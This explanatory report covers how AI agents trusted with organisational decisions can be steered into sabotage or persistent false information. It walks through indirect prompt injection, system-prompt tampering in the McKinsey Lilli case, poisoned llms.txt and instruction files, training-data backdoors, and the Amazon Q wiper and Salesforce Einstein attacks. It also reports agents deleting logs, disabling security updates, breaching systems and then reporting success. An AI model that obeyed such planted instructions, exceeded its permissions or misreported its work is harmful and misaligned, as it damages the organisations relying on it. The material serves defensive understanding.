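# Misuse of AI agents for sabotage and long-term misinformation in organisations that trust agents with decisions

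## What it means to trust an agent with decisions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read, write and act over several steps towards a goal. Organisations use agents to write software, sort job applications, answer customers and buy supplies. In each case, the agent makes part of a decision that an employee used to make in full. Anyone who can influence the agent can therefore influence the decision, possibly without breaking into a computer. They can use this influence to disrupt the organisation's work, or to plant a false statement that staff and the agent keep using long afterwards.

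An invented manufacturer of industrial pumps uses a purchasing agent. The agent reads the quotations, price lists and test certificates that suppliers send. It saves facts about each supplier, such as that one foundry delivers castings in three weeks. When the firm needs parts, the agent ranks the bids for a human buyer, and it can place orders below 2,000 euros on its own.

### The parts of an agent

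The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. By itself it cannot look up a price or send an order. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States describe how developers add external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows to the model.

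Tools are programs that the model can call. The purchasing agent has a search function, an email account and a connection to the ordering system. The model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. An error in what the model writes can therefore lead to an incorrect order.

The manufacturer, as the agent's operator, also gives the model standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, before any user speaks to it. For the purchasing agent, these might list the approved suppliers and explain how to weigh delivery time against price. The system prompt is part of the *context*, which is all the text given to the model when it produces an answer. The context can also include the buyer's question, pages of a quotation, old notes and results from tools.

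A new employee given the same pile of paper would know the manager's memo from the salesman's brochure, but a model can't be relied on to make that distinction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Developers can mark some passages as data and train a model to give priority to instructions, but the model still predicts the next token from all the text so far.

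*Retrieval* means fetching passages from a document store and placing them in the context so that the answer can draw on them. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a security study of Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, describes the usual procedure. Software splits the organisation's documents into blocks and converts each block into a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the blocks whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds those blocks to the prompt. Because the matching measures relevance and not truth, a false price list for castings can match a question about castings as well as the real one does.

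*Long-term memory* consists of notes that an agent saves in one session and uses in later ones. The foundry's three weeks is such a note. The agent may have taken it from a quotation in March, and may read the note again in October without the quotation. People can then trace it to a document and an author only if the developers chose to store that information.

### Informing, recommending, acting

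Engineers have graded the division of labour between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to work without its user's involvement, and argue that designers can choose this separately from the agent's capability. By this definition, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than a simple one that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised.

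Published scales of AI autonomy use terms inconsistently. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, "consultant" is the AI's role, while on Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user's. A coarser division is enough for the question of trust in decisions, based on whether the organisation takes information, a recommendation or an action from the agent.

**The agent informs.** The buyer asks which suppliers can deliver a shaft seal by March, and the agent returns a list with a short summary of each offer. The buyer still decides what to ask, which considerations count and whom to choose. She can check each summary against the supplier's quotation, but a supplier missing from the list is harder to notice because she has no quotation to check. Feng and colleagues consider agents well suited to high-stakes expert work when they leave the planning to the user. This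 seems right, but *Defining AI Agents* notes a risk of over-reliance even at Level 1 of autonomy.

**The agent recommends.** Now the agent ranks four bids and gives its reasons. The buyer makes the final choice, so this is still *decision support*, in which the agent gathers, summarises, ranks or recommends, and a person or procedure decides. But she now checks less. She will probably look at the price and delivery date of the top bid, perhaps at the runner-up's, and consider whether the reasons make sense. She will seldom redo the ranking, because that would take up the time the agent was meant to save.

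A person's control over a decision depends largely on how much the agent has settled before asking them. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a research report. A consultative version may ask the user what the report should look like, while a more autonomous version picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Both involve the user, but one who only confirms has much less control over the decision, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the second design. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, makes the problem worse.

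**The agent acts.** No person reviews a small order before the agent places it. People set the spending limit and decide which actions need approval beforehand, then check orders, invoices and logs afterwards. At the far end of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The six agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and they want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

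In the same week, the purchasing agent informs the buyer about seals, recommends a foundry for a large contract and orders gaskets by itself. The degree of trust therefore depends on the task, not the agent, and a manufacturer that asks how autonomous its agent is will get a misleading answer. The three tasks also share a memory. If the note about the foundry's delivery time is false, the buyer may read it in a summary, and the agent may use it to rank foundries or place a small order because of it. A control on orders alone would catch only the order.

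### Misuse, error and overreach

An agent is *compromised* when someone without the authority to direct it influences its behaviour, whether or not that person broke into any computer. The definition depends on authority because the culprit may be a legitimate user. The six agencies give an example in which an organisation gives an agent broad permission to write files so that it can install software patches. An insider from outside the privileged IT group, who is allowed to use the agent but has no authority to have logs deleted, asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs.

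*Sabotage* is deliberate disruption of an organisation's work. It can be open destruction, as when an agent cancels every pending order and the assembly line stops, or quiet degradation, as when an agent favours a slightly worse foundry each month and the pumps fail a little more often. *Persistent false information* is a false statement that stays in an agent's memory or an organisation's records and affects later work. A saboteur can use it, but agents also produce false statements by accident.

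Language models often make mistakes. One reason, according to the six agencies, is that developers typically train them to produce text that resembles what people rate highly, which is not the same as training them to recognise the limits of their knowledge. When a model lacks information, it may fill the gap with something plausible. The purchasing agent could record a delivery time that appears in no document, even if nobody had manipulated it.

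An agent can also exceed its task unprompted. The agencies give the example of an agent that is meant to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require reboots. Real cases have followed. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* recounts how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It also recounts the news in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, told ITPro that an agent may delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine. These cases are good evidence that agents can do serious damage with the access they have or find, but they don't show that outsiders are steering companies' agents.

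The difference matters even when a wrong delivery date does the same damage whoever caused it, mostly because an adversary chooses which error to cause. A fair number of ordinary errors land where someone will notice them or where they do no harm. A person who wants to hurt the manufacturer picks a fact that matters, words the false version so that it looks normal, and tries again after a failure. An agent's average error rate in everyday use is therefore a poor guide to how it will fare under attack. An attack also takes more work to repair than a mistake, because the firm must correct the note and also find out who wrote it and what else that person tampered with. The three causes can leave identical entries in the record, so whoever finds the wrong date will usually not know at first which one produced it.

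### The confused deputy

A hotel porter carries a master key and takes luggage to whichever room the guest names. If a dishonest guest names someone else's room, the porter unlocks it and puts the bags inside. The guest has then got a door opened that their own key would not open, without stealing the master key or bribing the porter.

A *confused deputy* is a trusted program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging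 output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler wrote over it, destroying the billing information.

Hardy's diagnosis still holds. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when they later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would have to supply his own permission along with the destination. In the hotel example, the guest would give the porter his room key, and the porter would not use the master key.

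David C argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview. The model may comply. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, and the system only makes recommendations. This is called *indirect prompt injection*, where an agent reads instructions placed in other material and follows them as if its user had given them. David C thinks there will probably never be a complete fix, so he advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of these attacks.

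People inside an organisation can exploit a trusted agent, just as outsiders can. RoyChowdhury et al. set their study in a fictional company where a saleswoman has no say in strategy but can save documents to a shared drive. When the sales director asks Copilot a question, it may retrieve the saleswoman's document, and she could then influence a decision from which she was excluded.

The six agencies set their own scenario in procurement. An organisation gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. The scenario is hypothetical, but the pump manufacturer's arrangement has the same structure on a smaller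 scale. A supplier is allowed to send a quotation but not to edit the firm's notes, reorder its ranking or place its orders, yet the agent that reads the quotation can do all of these.

### How far organisations have gone

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the August report on McKinsey's yearly survey, found that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Scaling is the stage after experimenting and piloting. Most of it happens outside purchasing. About 5 percent of all respondents reported scaling agents in supply chain and inventory management, compared with roughly a tenth each in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

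The figures come from 1,719 people in 97 countries who reported on their own employers in May and June 2026, so they are best taken as a rough guide. A larger problem is that they measure how widely firms use agents, not what the agents decide. McKinsey's definition covers AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps on their own. An agent that drafts replies for staff to approve could fit it, and so could one that pays invoices. The report doesn't show which decisions firms delegate, up to what amount, or how often a person overrules the agent. Half of the respondents who use AI in their work said it helps them make better decisions. That suggests AI output already informs many decisions, but it is an opinion about AI tools in general, and people who had unknowingly acted on corrupted advice might well have given the same answer.

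Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with the interface through which other developers use its models. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of all tool calls on that interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Cosmic, a software vendor that summarised the same research, puts back-office automation at 9.1 percent and finance and accounting at 4 percent. According to Anthropic figures that Cosmic also cites, 80 percent of tool calls come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 percent appear to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8 percent of actions appear irreversible.

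These numbers come from one company's customers and count steps rather than decisions. The purchasing agent might make thirty tool calls to rank four bids for a single decision. A human in the loop may have studied the bids or just clicked a button. A false delivery time in the agent's memory would presumably count as reversible, since anyone with access can delete the note, but the manufacturer will keep ordering based on it until somebody discovers the error.

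## How someone gains influence over an organisation's agent

The pump manufacturer's suppliers send its purchasing agent text every day, and a dishonest supplier could influence the agent through a price quotation. Other people might change the agent's standing instructions, supply software that it installs, edit the files it relies on, or tamper with its model's training text. These routes require very different access, and some leave far more evidence for an investigator than others.

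### Material the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection requires the least access. A supplier can include a sentence addressed to the agent in a quotation, perhaps in white type on a white page, and email the quotation to the manufacturer as usual.

If the model obeys, the supplier's gain depends on the agent's tools. David C tells designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the purchasing agent, that would mean its search function, its email account and orders below 2,000 euros. An attacker will often get less, since the model may ignore the sentence, leaving the attacker to guess at better wording. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls because they can reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

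The influence normally ends with the task, when the quotation drops out of the context. It can last much longer if the agent saves a false note to its long-term memory, or if the quotation goes into a document store where later searches find it. The quotation stays in the inbox with the sender's address, which is fairly good evidence. A web page leaves weaker evidence, because its owner can remove the sentence an hour after the agent's visit. The manufacturer then has proof only if its logs contain the text the agent read.

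Attackers already leave such instructions on public web pages. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint described ten examples its researchers had found, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises in *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Some were nearly harmless. One was a false claim that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and another was an advertisement with instructions to credit a named man with the content and recommend him for consulting work. Others were meant to cause real damage, such as deleting files through a coding agent, disclosing secret access keys, or paying $5,000 through a PayPal link.

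Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint inferred from the exact amount and complete payment steps that the author meant the instruction for immediate use, not as a test. The inference is reasonable, but Infosecurity Magazine names no victim and no agent that obeyed. The common opening phrases it lists are crude and well known to security staff. A careful attacker would avoid them, so the ten examples are weak evidence of how many subtler instructions exist. For a firm that uses agents to choose suppliers, the advertisement may be the most relevant of the ten, since a supplier could have reason to plant one and nothing in the result would look like an attack.

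### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Websites have long had a problem that looks similar. Many keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a page asks for a customer's name, and the program behind it builds a command by adding whatever the visitor typed to the words "find the customer called". A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. This is called SQL injection, and one form with this flaw can let an attacker read or alter the whole database.

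Programmers can prevent it with a *parameterised query*. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it. The database interprets the command before the visitor's text fills the gap, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

A language model has no such gap, since it predicts each token from the whole context. It follows the buyer's instructions because its training made that the likely continuation, but a sentence in a quotation can make a different continuation likely. Tags that mark the quotation as data are also tokens, so they make the model less likely to follow that sentence but can't guarantee that it won't. David C points out that filters that block known phrases can be evaded because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

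David C grants that prompt injection and SQL injection look alike. He rejects the comparison because engineers who think they are facing the old problem will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, and they may believe a vendor who claims to sell one. Specialists described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of attacks if organisations build models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

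### The system prompt and settings

Someone who can edit the system prompt doesn't have to trick the model, because developers train models to follow system prompts. The attacker needs write access to wherever the operator keeps the prompt, such as a database, a configuration file or an administrator's web page. They can then influence every answer the agent gives to every user. At the pump manufacturer, an attacker could double the weight the prompt gives delivery time, and the agent would rank all later bids accordingly until someone read the prompt and noticed the change.

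The consulting firm McKinsey may have come close to this in early 2026. Lilli, the internal assistant it launched in 2023, answers consultants' questions and searches more than 100,000 internal documents. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, over 70 percent of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees had adopted it. CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that he had asked a model to pick prominent organisations with public policies for reporting security flaws, and that it chose McKinsey.

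On 28 February, CodeWall set an AI agent on Lilli without giving it a login. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where one program can send requests to another. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of these saved users' searches to a database. Lilli's programmers had used parameterised queries for the text of each search, but their code copied the names of the data fields straight into the SQL command, so the agent could inject SQL through a field name. Error messages revealed a little more about the command with each attempt, and after 15 attempts the agent received real data. CodeWall claims that the agent had full read and write access within two hours. Price put the cost at $20.

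CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts that it could access. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, without releasing new software. CodeWall says this might have led to altered financial models and recommendations, confidential data appearing in answers, and the removal of safety instructions. Consultants would have trusted the results because they came from the firm's own tool. CodeWall describes its testing as verification only, and nobody has reported finding a changed prompt.

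CodeWall notified McKinsey on 1 March, McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day, and CodeWall published its account on 9 March. A McKinsey spokesperson told The Stack that the firm had fixed the vulnerability within hours. The spokesperson said the firm's investigation, with help from an outside forensics company, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't mention the prompts, so it neither supports nor contradicts CodeWall's claim that it could have changed them.

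In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, Kiledjian (2026), a security analyst who took no part in the test, considers the flaw credible but the scale CodeWall claimed unproven. He points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or samples. Its figures might count records that the agent retrieved, or only rows that it knew to exist. Kiledjian distinguishes between the data an attacker could have reached, the data the agent opened and the data it took away. CodeWall and McKinsey could then both be right, because CodeWall described the data that could be reached and McKinsey described the data that anyone had opened.

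Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour claim, because attackers usually extract data slowly by this method. He disputes CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no log trail. It does leave one if the organisation logs changes to its database and keeps old versions of its prompts. CodeWall equates the 57,000 accounts with "every employee on the platform", but puts the workforce at only about 43,000. Former staff might explain the difference. The Wharton business school commentary *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) refers to 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall counted 95 "configs" under a heading that combined prompts with model settings.

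There is also a dispute over whether McKinsey's disclosure policy allowed such a test. Price thinks it did, and he told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the blog post before publication. If they did, CodeWall is unlikely to have invented the core of the story, although McKinsey had no obligation to correct every figure. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* notes that CodeWall also had something to gain from a striking result.

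The flaw was an old and common type, but it mattered more than usual because McKinsey stored the prompts in the same place as the chat logs. Someone who could use it to steal data could also change the advice the system gave. Operators can also leave an agent open to outsiders when its software has no flaw. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that many users of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can manage its user's inbox, had exposed its administration page to the internet.

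An attacker can also use something the agent reads to make it change its own settings, so that reading it once has a lasting effect. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case that the security firm Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Someone had planted an instruction file, of the kind developers often write for coding agents, that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained an order to install malicious software. Forever's product blocked the installation. When the firm's researchers tested the file on OpenAI's Codex, the agent obeyed in more than 90 percent of attempts. It first changed its settings for the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whatever project the user opened.

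The researchers then wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. About half the time, it followed their instructions and changed a setting so that its requests, along with the user's login token, went to a server the researchers controlled. Whoever runs such a server can answer in place of the real model, which gives them more control than editing the system prompt would. A vendor ran these tests using files designed to succeed, and nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. Operating systems require approval before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

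### Tools and software packages

An attacker who controls a program that the agent runs can do whatever the program's permissions allow, without persuading the model of anything further. The program keeps running until someone removes it. If it has copied passwords or access keys, the attacker can return even after it is removed.

Some attackers break into the software that developers use to build agents. Fortune (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw several attackers exploit a flaw in Langflow, a widely used program of this kind. The flaw let them run their own code without logging in, and they used it to steal credentials and install malware.

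Other attackers can wait for an agent to fetch their code. Coding agents often install *packages*, ready-made software that anyone can publish in public libraries such as npm and PyPI. Many websites now offer agents a documentation file called llms.txt, which describes a product and often explains how to install it. In August 2026, several outlets reported on an Israeli start-up's study of these files. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the start-up as Pandex.

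Pandex examined files from defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports 8,265 files on 6,214 domains, with files on 120 sites pointing to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware reports 8,565 files and 237 such references, so the totals are approximate. These references come from typing errors, renamed products and abandoned projects. Anyone who registers one of the unregistered names can choose what an agent installs when it follows the reference.

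To see whether agents did this, Pandex registered several of the names and published harmless packages that only contacted its server. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar reports that one came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and that a few dozen more followed. The researchers traced installations to Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. In a separate test, they asked agents to build a small project from a vendor's documentation. Two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, ran the planted package at least 90 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 on medium effort ran it about 30 percent of the time.

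The vendor, not the attacker, wrote the instructions, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense. The user wanted the agent to follow the vendor's documentation, so even a model that could always tell who wrote each sentence would have had a good reason to run the command. To avoid the attack, it would have had to check who owned the package, which the agents generally didn't do.

At least one real attacker registered an unclaimed package name before Pandex could. The documentation of Clerk, a company that sells login software, contained a command for a package that did not exist, and someone had published malware under that name. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned it, according to *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер. The company said that an agent was safe if it took the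 program from Clerk's own package, but could otherwise have installed the malware. The Bosnian news site Mondo adds that nobody knows whether any infections occurred.

An installation like this leaves an innocent-looking record. Хакер explains that security software records a trusted agent fetching a package from a trusted library, as developers do all day. An attacker may not need an error in someone's documentation, because models sometimes invent names for packages and web domains. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker could register an invented name in advance and wait for an agent to use it.

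*What is actually inside llms.txt*, by the web archive Common Crawl, examined 584,107 non-empty llms.txt documentation files from a large random sample of sites in July 2026. It found that a small share contained instructions to the model reading them, though many of these could be harmless, such as a request to cite the site. Parked domains that advertised themselves to agents accounted for 2.54 percent of the files.

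### An employee's ordinary write access

A clerk at the pump manufacturer updates the delivery records. If she changes the foundry's delivery time from three weeks to six, the purchasing agent will read six, and the foundry will drop in the ranking. She needs only the access her job gives her. She also does not need to write an instruction that a filter might catch, because a plausible number is enough.

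She has less control over the agent than someone who can edit the system prompt, because her change affects only the answers that draw on that record. But she knows which records the agent uses and what a normal entry looks like, which an outsider would have to guess. The saleswoman in the study by RoyChowdhury and colleagues had the same advantage when she saved a document to the shared drive. The false figure stays in the record until somebody corrects it, and a copy in the agent's long-term memory can remain even after that.

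In principle this is the easiest route to trace, because many record systems store the account name and time of each change. But the clerk also makes hundreds of legitimate edits, and she can call this one a typing error. An insider may also use the agent to remove the evidence, as in the six agencies' example of the employee who had an agent delete firewall logs.

Organisations often don't check whether the text that agents rely on has changed. In June 2026, webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) surveyed 589 domains in the hosting industry and found llms.txt files on 110. None of the 110 companies signed the file or published a checksum, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The specification for these files provides for neither. Plugins had generated 28 of the files automatically, and quite possibly nobody at those companies has ever read them. The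 survey can't show whether the companies keep an edit history internally, but an agent that reads such a file from outside can't distinguish the approved version from one that an employee changed without approval.

### The model's training data

Developers train language models on text that comes largely from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into a future model's training data. *Training-data poisoning* means doing this to change how the model behaves. Often the attacker wants to create a *backdoor*, which makes the model work normally until a certain phrase appears in its context and then do what the attacker intended.

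Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more malicious text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed malicious documents into the training data. The amount of data increased with model size, from 6 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest.

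Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed nearly constant, even though the largest collection was about 43 times the size of the smallest. An attack that required a fixed percentage would have needed about 43 times as much poisoned text in the largest collection. They saw the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller collection for a particular purpose.

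The finding suggests that poisoning is easier than researchers had believed, but 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for larger models. The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data. An outsider has to get them past the developer's selection and filtering, and cannot know in advance which model a given company will use. Poisoning is therefore a poor first choice for a supplier who wants one contract from the pump manufacturer.

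Fine-tuning is a more realistic way to influence an agent. CodeWall listed fine-tuned models among the parts of Lilli, and the pump manufacturer might fine-tune its own model on ten years of purchasing decisions. Anyone who can add to those records, including the clerk, could then influence the model.

Deleting the poisoned document after training does not remove the effect, which lasts until the operator retrains or replaces the model. If the poison was in the original training data, every other organisation that uses the model has the same problem. The manufacturer would also find little to investigate, because its system prompt, documents and packages would show no tampering. The evidence would be in the training data, which the model's developer holds and customers can seldom inspect, and in odd behaviour that may appear only in response to a trigger phrase.

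## How a compromised agent disrupts operations

A saboteur who gains influence over an agent can use whatever permissions the organisation has given it. Suppose the pump manufacturer lets its purchasing agent clear out expired orders, update supplier records and write to suppliers about missing paperwork. These are reasonable jobs for an agent, but a saboteur can use any of them to harm the firm. The harm takes four forms: destroying something the firm needs, altering it, blocking its use, or slowing the work.

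| Kind of sabotage | Permission the agent already holds | Damage | When staff would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Delete expired orders | The agent deletes every order, and parts stop arriving | Within hours or days |
| Altering | Update suppliers' contact details | Orders go to an address that the saboteur controls | When an expected delivery fails to come |
| Blocking | Suspend a supplier whose certificate has lapsed | The firm cannot order from its best foundry | At the next order, though the suspension looks routine |
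| Slowing | Ask suppliers for missing documents | Every purchase takes a week longer | Perhaps never |

The times are estimates for an invented firm. Real times depend a good deal on whether anyone needs the damaged thing that day.

### Destroying

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. In July 2025, the official release included a hacker's instruction for Q to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

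Amazon keeps the extension's code in a public repository, where anyone can propose a change. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to an overly broad access token in the system that builds the extension. The token let the hacker add code to the repository, and the build system automatically included that code in the next release. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) dates the release to 17 July.

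The instruction then relied on permissions that developers themselves had given Q. A coding agent needs to change files and run commands, and if a developer has logged in to a cloud service on the same computer, the agent may be able to use that login too. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists local files, cloud storage, rented servers and user accounts among the instruction's targets, and notes that the hacker presented the deletions as a cleaning job.

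No one has reported that the wiper prompt in the Amazon Q extension for VS Code deleted anything. AWS inspected the code and found that it had reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error. 404 Media also thought the risk of wiping was low. The hacker told the outlet that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have done much worse with the same access. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations, but that figure counts every installation since the extension's launch, so it greatly overstates how many people were at risk from one release.

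Amazon learned of the problem from security researchers on 23 July and released a clean version the next day, according to mbgsec. Fortune reports that the bad version was public for only two days, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. Amazon had checked and published the release without noticing the instruction. The syntax error probably also delayed the discovery, because developers would have complained within minutes if their files had vanished. McLaughlin, who covered the case for The Information, criticised AWS for failing to admit what had happened.

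Users may not get a chance to stop such a command. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged a separate weakness in Q and Kiro, another AWS coding tool. Both could run some commands without asking the user to confirm them, and invisible characters could disguise some of those commands.

### Altering

Many companies keep their customer records in software from Salesforce, whose assistant Einstein can search and summarise those records. In August 2025, the security start-up Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference how an outsider could make Einstein overwrite customers' email addresses.

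Einstein comes without permission to change records. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* explains that a customer's administrator can add that permission, and that adding the ready-made action for updating a contact takes two clicks. An administrator might well do this to save staff some typing.

Salesforce had anticipated indirect prompt injection. Most agents read search results before deciding what to do next, but Einstein displayed them directly on the screen without the model reading them. Zenity's researchers found that the results still stayed in the conversation, and that the model read them when the user asked a follow-up question.

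The researchers planted their instruction in customer support requests, which outsiders can often submit by email or through a public web form without logging in. The model saw only each request's subject line, which holds up to 255 characters, so they split the instruction across several requests. Einstein showed only the first three results on screen, so the planted requests could influence the model without the employee seeing anything odd.

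The attack then needed an employee to ask for a list of open cases, followed by a question about the first one. Einstein responded by changing the email address of every contact. Zenity calls this a "0-click" attack because the employee does not have to open a file or click a link. The attacker still has to wait for somebody to ask the right questions, but such questions are common enough that the wait could be short.

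In the version that Zenity presented at the conference, Einstein replaced the addresses with ones at a domain the attacker controlled. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, each new address contained the old one in encoded form, so the attacker could tell whom a message was for. An attacker could then read and forward every message without either side missing one, and the company might find out only when someone looked closely at an address. If every customer had the same address instead, an employee comparing two records would see the problem, and customers would soon complain that they had received no reply.

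Zenity wrote that Salesforce had given no date for a fix and that the attack still worked. In SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, Salesforce says it fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025, before the conference. Zenity found hundreds of Salesforce installations that were possible targets because they had the kind of automation the attack used, but neither Zenity nor SecurityWeek reports a real victim.

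An attacker can also change what an employee sees without changing the records. SecurityWeek describes another Zenity demonstration, in which a user asked Google's Gemini for a customer's bank account and got the attacker's instead. A firm that paid into the wrong account would probably find out when the customer asked for the money, and its records would still show the correct account number. Google has since deployed defences against this type of attack.

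### Blocking

A saboteur can also leave data intact but stop people from using it. The instruction in Amazon Q would have done some of this by deleting user accounts. The people who needed those accounts would have noticed the next time they tried to log in.

A block is much harder to recognise as sabotage when it looks like a decision. If the purchasing agent marks the foundry as suspended, the buyer will see the suspension as soon as she tries to place an order. But she may assume that a colleague in quality control had a reason, and order from the second-best foundry. Her mistake could last until somebody asks quality control about the suspension.

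An attacker can disrupt operations by stopping the agent itself from working, for example by planting documents that make an assistant refuse to answer. If the organisation has given up the manual procedure, its staff then have to wait until the agent works again or remember how they used to do the job.

### Slowing

Sabotage by delay is much older than AI. In January 1944, the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, issued its *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* to help ordinary people in enemy territory hinder the authorities. Much of it covers physical sabotage, such as starting fires, damaging tyres and putting sand in engines, but it also describes a type that needs no tools, only "faulty decisions" and a lack of cooperation. The CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019) lists "befuddling middle managers" among the intended results.

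Clerks were to confuse similar names, copy down wrong quantities and misfile essential documents. Managers were to demand three approvals where one would do and refer questions to committees of at least five. Another suggestion, to order new materials only when stocks have almost run out, would work well against the pump manufacturer, because the slightest delay in delivery would then stop production.

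The agency advised saboteurs to find out which mistakes were normal in their line of work and then make more of them. A supervisor would have trouble telling a clerk who did this from a careless one. The method had serious weaknesses, which the agency acknowledged. Deliberate stupidity goes against human nature, so saboteurs needed encouragement. They feared arrest, nobody could direct them closely, and each could do only a little damage. A compromised AI agent would largely lack these weaknesses, since it needs no encouragement and can make the same small mistake in every letter it handles.

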